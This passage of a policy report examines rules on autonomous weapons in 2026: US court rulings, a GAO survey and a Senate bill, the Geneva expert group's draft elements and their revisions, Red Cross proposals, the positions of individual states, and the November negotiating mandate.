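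The courts have so far reached different results under two laws. In August, a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases are about how the government may treat a supplier, and they do not decide how much human judgment a weapon needs.

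### Following the rules, and writing them into law

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

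Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The principles also come from a 2021 memo that is less binding than the directive. But the directive depends on the same kind of work. Its monitoring rule is useless if nobody is assigned to monitor. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the White House has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds.

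Some senators want to put the rules into law, where a defense secretary could not change them alone. The bill the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would require appropriate levels of human judgment and make the senior review a legal duty. It would also settle points the directive leaves open. Operators would need a way to supervise a weapon and stop an engagement, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. Such a record might have warned the Patriot crews of 2003 about false missile tracks.

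The bill does not define "appropriate" either. It requires that operators be able to intervene, which would be hard to do with a drone that must keep searching for targets after it loses its radio link, so the bill could restrict such weapons more than the directive does. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more of these decisions to the Pentagon.

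## The Geneva draft rules of 2026

On 4 September 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed on a set of "elements" that are the nearest thing to international rules on autonomous weapons. The elements create no new legal duties, but governments will probably start from them if they ever write a treaty.

Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced the agreement. Italy is one of the 128 states involved, all of which belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). They decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without deciding whether it would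 be binding. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years, which focused on a single draft that he kept revising.

### The definition

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording the experts had provisionally agreed on by then. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still meet the definition if an operator sets the type of target in advance. A weapon that only destroys equipment can also qualify, despite the word "lethal".

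Hours before the group adopted its report, in den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood the final wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, and the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A state could not avoid the definition by declaring that it had designed a weapon mainly for something else.

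He also explained that "specific group of targets" covers targets that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that finds its own targets within a category still meets the definition. The US directive makes much the same distinction, so the difficulty with the drone sent after three particular trucks remains.

### What changed in 2026

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
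|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Understanding the weapon | People should understand its capabilities and limits, through testing and training | Its use and anticipated effects "can be understood" |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law | The chair deleted the clause |
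| Investigations | States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on possible violations | The chair cut the clause to its essence |

In March, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute. In September, the chair reordered the words to separate "human" from "control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records several reasons for the change. Israel thought the old phrase encouraged people to think it required ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that human supervision is only one of the controls that keep a weapon within the law.

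Singapore objected to a related proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It argued that an air-defence system may have only seconds to respond, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is true of missile defence, but it is a poor reason to relax the rule for a drone that searches a city for half an hour.

The rewording probably matters less than the effort spent on it suggests. The Red Cross holds that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily the weapon itself, and states had never agreed to require constant supervision. Greece accepted the new phrase because the surrounding text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh raised a more serious concern about the draft's wording that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", which could reduce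 their role to approving a procedure long before the attack.

The words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" entered the draft in 2026 and were not in the December text. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the final session, urged states to keep them. Mexico and Peru agreed. Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately", since no system is perfectly predictable.

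According to a United Nations transcript, Britain's delegate doubted that "traceable" meant what its supporters thought. She said the term usually refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, not to finding the person accountable for it, and suggested keeping only "explainable". Investigators need to do both, but in Zaporizhzhia they could only reconstruct part of the data and decision logic.

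According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair kept the disputed terminology and added an explanation of what it required. He also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon with a duty to ensure that it can be understood. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that when he presented the adopted report the following week, he mentioned only this last requirement and none of the three words. The general idea therefore survived, but he gave no sign that a state must be able to explain an individual strike. A requirement to understand a weapon's use and effects is closer to Wood's standard of predictability than to explainability.

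The clause on manufacture and transfer was deleted because of a dispute over one verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while in den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons reaching unintended users. More text was cut in the last days of talks, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

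### Clauses against error

The December text prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. This would rule out releasing a drone over a town to attack anything warm. How the rule applies to the truck-hunting drone from the previous section, which has a 70% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle in half an hour if no real target is present, is much less clear. Its commander has anticipated that effect and could argue that the drone's single warhead limits it.

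The clause sets no maximum error rate and refers to existing law. Singapore pointed out that attackers are legally judged on what they could expect beforehand and don't have to predict perfectly. That standard is fair to commanders, but it makes the quality of testing decisive. The December text calls for realistic simulations of operational use but does not require a weapon to pass any particular test. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary".

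Under the draft rules, states should also take measures to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted "must" instead of "should", because it sees reducing bias as part of the legal duty to take precautions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked in *Box IV* (2026) for all the measures on testing, training and bias to become legal requirements.

Even with a stronger verb, the clause would not cover officers who approve targets from a system like Lavender without properly checking them, because software that only recommends targets is outside the experts' definition. For the weapons it does cover, the clause specifies no measures, such as a minimum time for review or a second source of information.

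### Clauses that could slow a fight

The December text limits the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements to keep a weapon's effects under control. These limits would also partly curb escalation, though the text never mentions it.

The number of engagements matters most here. A limit of five engagements would interrupt the 40-second exchange in the flash war model, which would be over before a ten-minute time limit took effect. Limiting engagements would also contain ordinary mistakes. If the drone in the city could keep firing, its error rate of one vehicle in 1,000 would produce an average of $1{,}200 \times 0.001 = 1.2$ mistaken attacks per half-hour, and a bad half-hour could produce four. A limit of one engagement would allow at most one mistaken attack, even though the drone would be no better at recognizing vehicles.

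The chair's suggestions during the final session left out the limit on the number of engagements. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to restore it. The Red Cross argued that it gave useful, concrete guidance about scale and did not merely repeat the other limits. He did not mention restoring it when he introduced the revised draft.

States also disagreed about whether they must adopt all the listed measures. The Red Cross considered all of them necessary for any autonomous weapon. It also considered them very general already, since none specifies a maximum area or duration. Canada replied that the measures depend on context and are neither existing obligations nor a list that states must apply in full. On Canada's reading, an army could limit the area without limiting the number of attacks. The Red Cross also noted that some measures in the draft then under discussion required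 only that a user be able to impose a limit, not that the user impose one.

Under a further clause, states should ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" matters because a drone with no antenna, which cannot receive an order to stop, could still comply by switching itself off after 30 minutes. A timer would prevent the drone from lying in a field for a week and then attacking, but a government that had just agreed a ceasefire could not use it to stop drones already in the air. The text sets no time limit for deactivation and does not require states to warn a rival that a weapon has malfunctioned.

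### Clauses on accountability

Under the draft rules, states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This directly addresses Matthias's worry about machines that learn to do things nobody set them to do. If a commander sends a weapon to attack radars and it is not allowed to add trucks to its target list, he cannot easily claim that the machine chose the trucks.

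The word "significantly" leaves the clause open to interpretation. Türkiye's delegate has already stated that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human approved earlier, including for self-protection. On that reading, an uncrewed vessel might return fire without further human approval, provided someone had authorised this before it sailed. The person who authorised it would still be accountable, but the risk of escalation would be greater.

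The December text also affirms that responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that states must ensure individual accountability under their existing obligations. It does not create a crime of recklessness, so the main gap in existing law remains.

The investigation clause covers only incidents that may have violated the law of armed conflict, which excludes many failures an army needs to know about. Shooting down a friendly aircraft by mistake is not normally a violation, and neither is a screen full of false missile tracks. The clause would therefore not have required anyone to warn the Patriot crews in Kuwait about the trouble in Jordan.

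The mechanisms in December were also internal, so the Russian army, for example, would investigate a Russian drone. Peru suggested dropping the word "internal". On 3 September, In den Bosch instead shortened the clause so that it would not dictate internal matters or interfere in them.

An investigation needs evidence, but the December text does not require a weapon to record what it sensed or a unit to keep logs. An army could therefore send drones without a video link, as in the reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, receive no sign of a violation and have no incident to investigate. States could fix much of this by requiring units to keep launch records on the ground and, where feasible, to check the results afterwards.

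The text addresses states and gives manufacturers no duties of their own, although designers have to take the prohibitions into account. Castellanos-Jankiewicz's objection that it gives companies no responsibility still applies. The deleted clause would have restricted the manufacture and sale of unlawful weapons, but it would not have made a company liable for a badly tested weapon. It also would not have covered Nvidia's small computers, because they are not weapons. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, which an outside investigator would want.

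### The Red Cross proposals

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for a treaty and wanted negotiations in 2027. It asked for the draft to add a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and to restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and missile launchers. It also wanted a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

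A bridge or a school can become a lawful target because of how an army uses it and lose that status when the army leaves, while a tank stays military. So if a weapon finds its target an hour after launch, a tank is much less likely than a school to have become civilian in the meantime. Under this rule, nobody could send an autonomous drone to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, whether or not army trucks refuelled there, so prosecutors would not have to find out what the operator believed about the trucks.

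Under the rule, an army whose enemy drives ordinary pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against them, though it could still attack them with piloted drones. This military disadvantage seems reasonable to accept, because these are the targets that software is most likely to confuse with civilian ones.

The ban on targeting people is more contentious. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands is protected from that moment, and a drone must recognise the gesture through smoke or at night. Nobody has shown that current systems can do so reliably. Russia and other opponents of new restrictions argue that autonomous weapons may cause less civilian harm. A ban would prevent armies from using a system that eventually proved better than soldiers. Sparrow, unlike Arkin, would accept that drawback. The word "directly" limits the ban, since a weapon could still attack a tank with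 its crew inside.

### Why states disagree

By August, more than 70 states, including 66 members of the Convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called on states to negotiate an instrument. Austria, a leading advocate, wants a common legal position because otherwise each country will interpret existing law in its own way. It argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing.

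The Lieber Institute article finds three arguments in every American intervention: existing law already requires human judgement about distinction, proportionality and precautions; fixed standards of control could put American forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them; and commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain accountable throughout.

The first argument is right about the principles, but existing law does not specify how long a commander may let a drone search or what records a unit must keep. The Pentagon evidently agrees that armies need more than general principles, because its directive adds testing rules and senior reviews. The second argument is good against one-sided restraint but weaker against a treaty that would also bind enemies, although compliance would be hard to verify.

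Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions or prohibitions. It considers human control important but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. Existing law already covered the Zaporizhzhia strike but, if the Ukrainian account is accurate, did not prevent it.

Türkiye objected to treating the text as a step toward a binding instrument. It joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" reflects only duties a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on targeting and weapons reviews, so the same "must" may cover fewer duties for Türkiye than for its neighbours. China supported developing rules within the Convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to all.

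These reservations help explain how 128 states could agree. Introducing an article on the final report, the Lieber Institute wrote that the report "does little more than reiterate existing" law. That is mostly fair, though states have now at least agreed on what they are talking about and on a list of possible controls.

### The November mandate

The Convention's members met again from 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) asked them for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal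 consensus*, cites a Swiss report that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a binding ban.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules and some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The meeting ended in the early hours of 21 November with a two-year mandate for a group of experts to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. The instrument could be a binding protocol.

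Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty finished by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

The wording shows some progress, because the new group has to produce an instrument rather than elements that might one day go into one, as the previous group did. But no army has to change anything in the meantime, and any one of the 128 states could still block a binding result in 2028. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that chose to join it.

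Supporters of a treaty could negotiate among themselves outside the Convention, as governments did in the 1990s when they banned anti-personnel mines. They could then write stricter rules without American or Russian consent. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably begin without at least the United States and Russia. Russia has said it considers work in other forums counterproductive.
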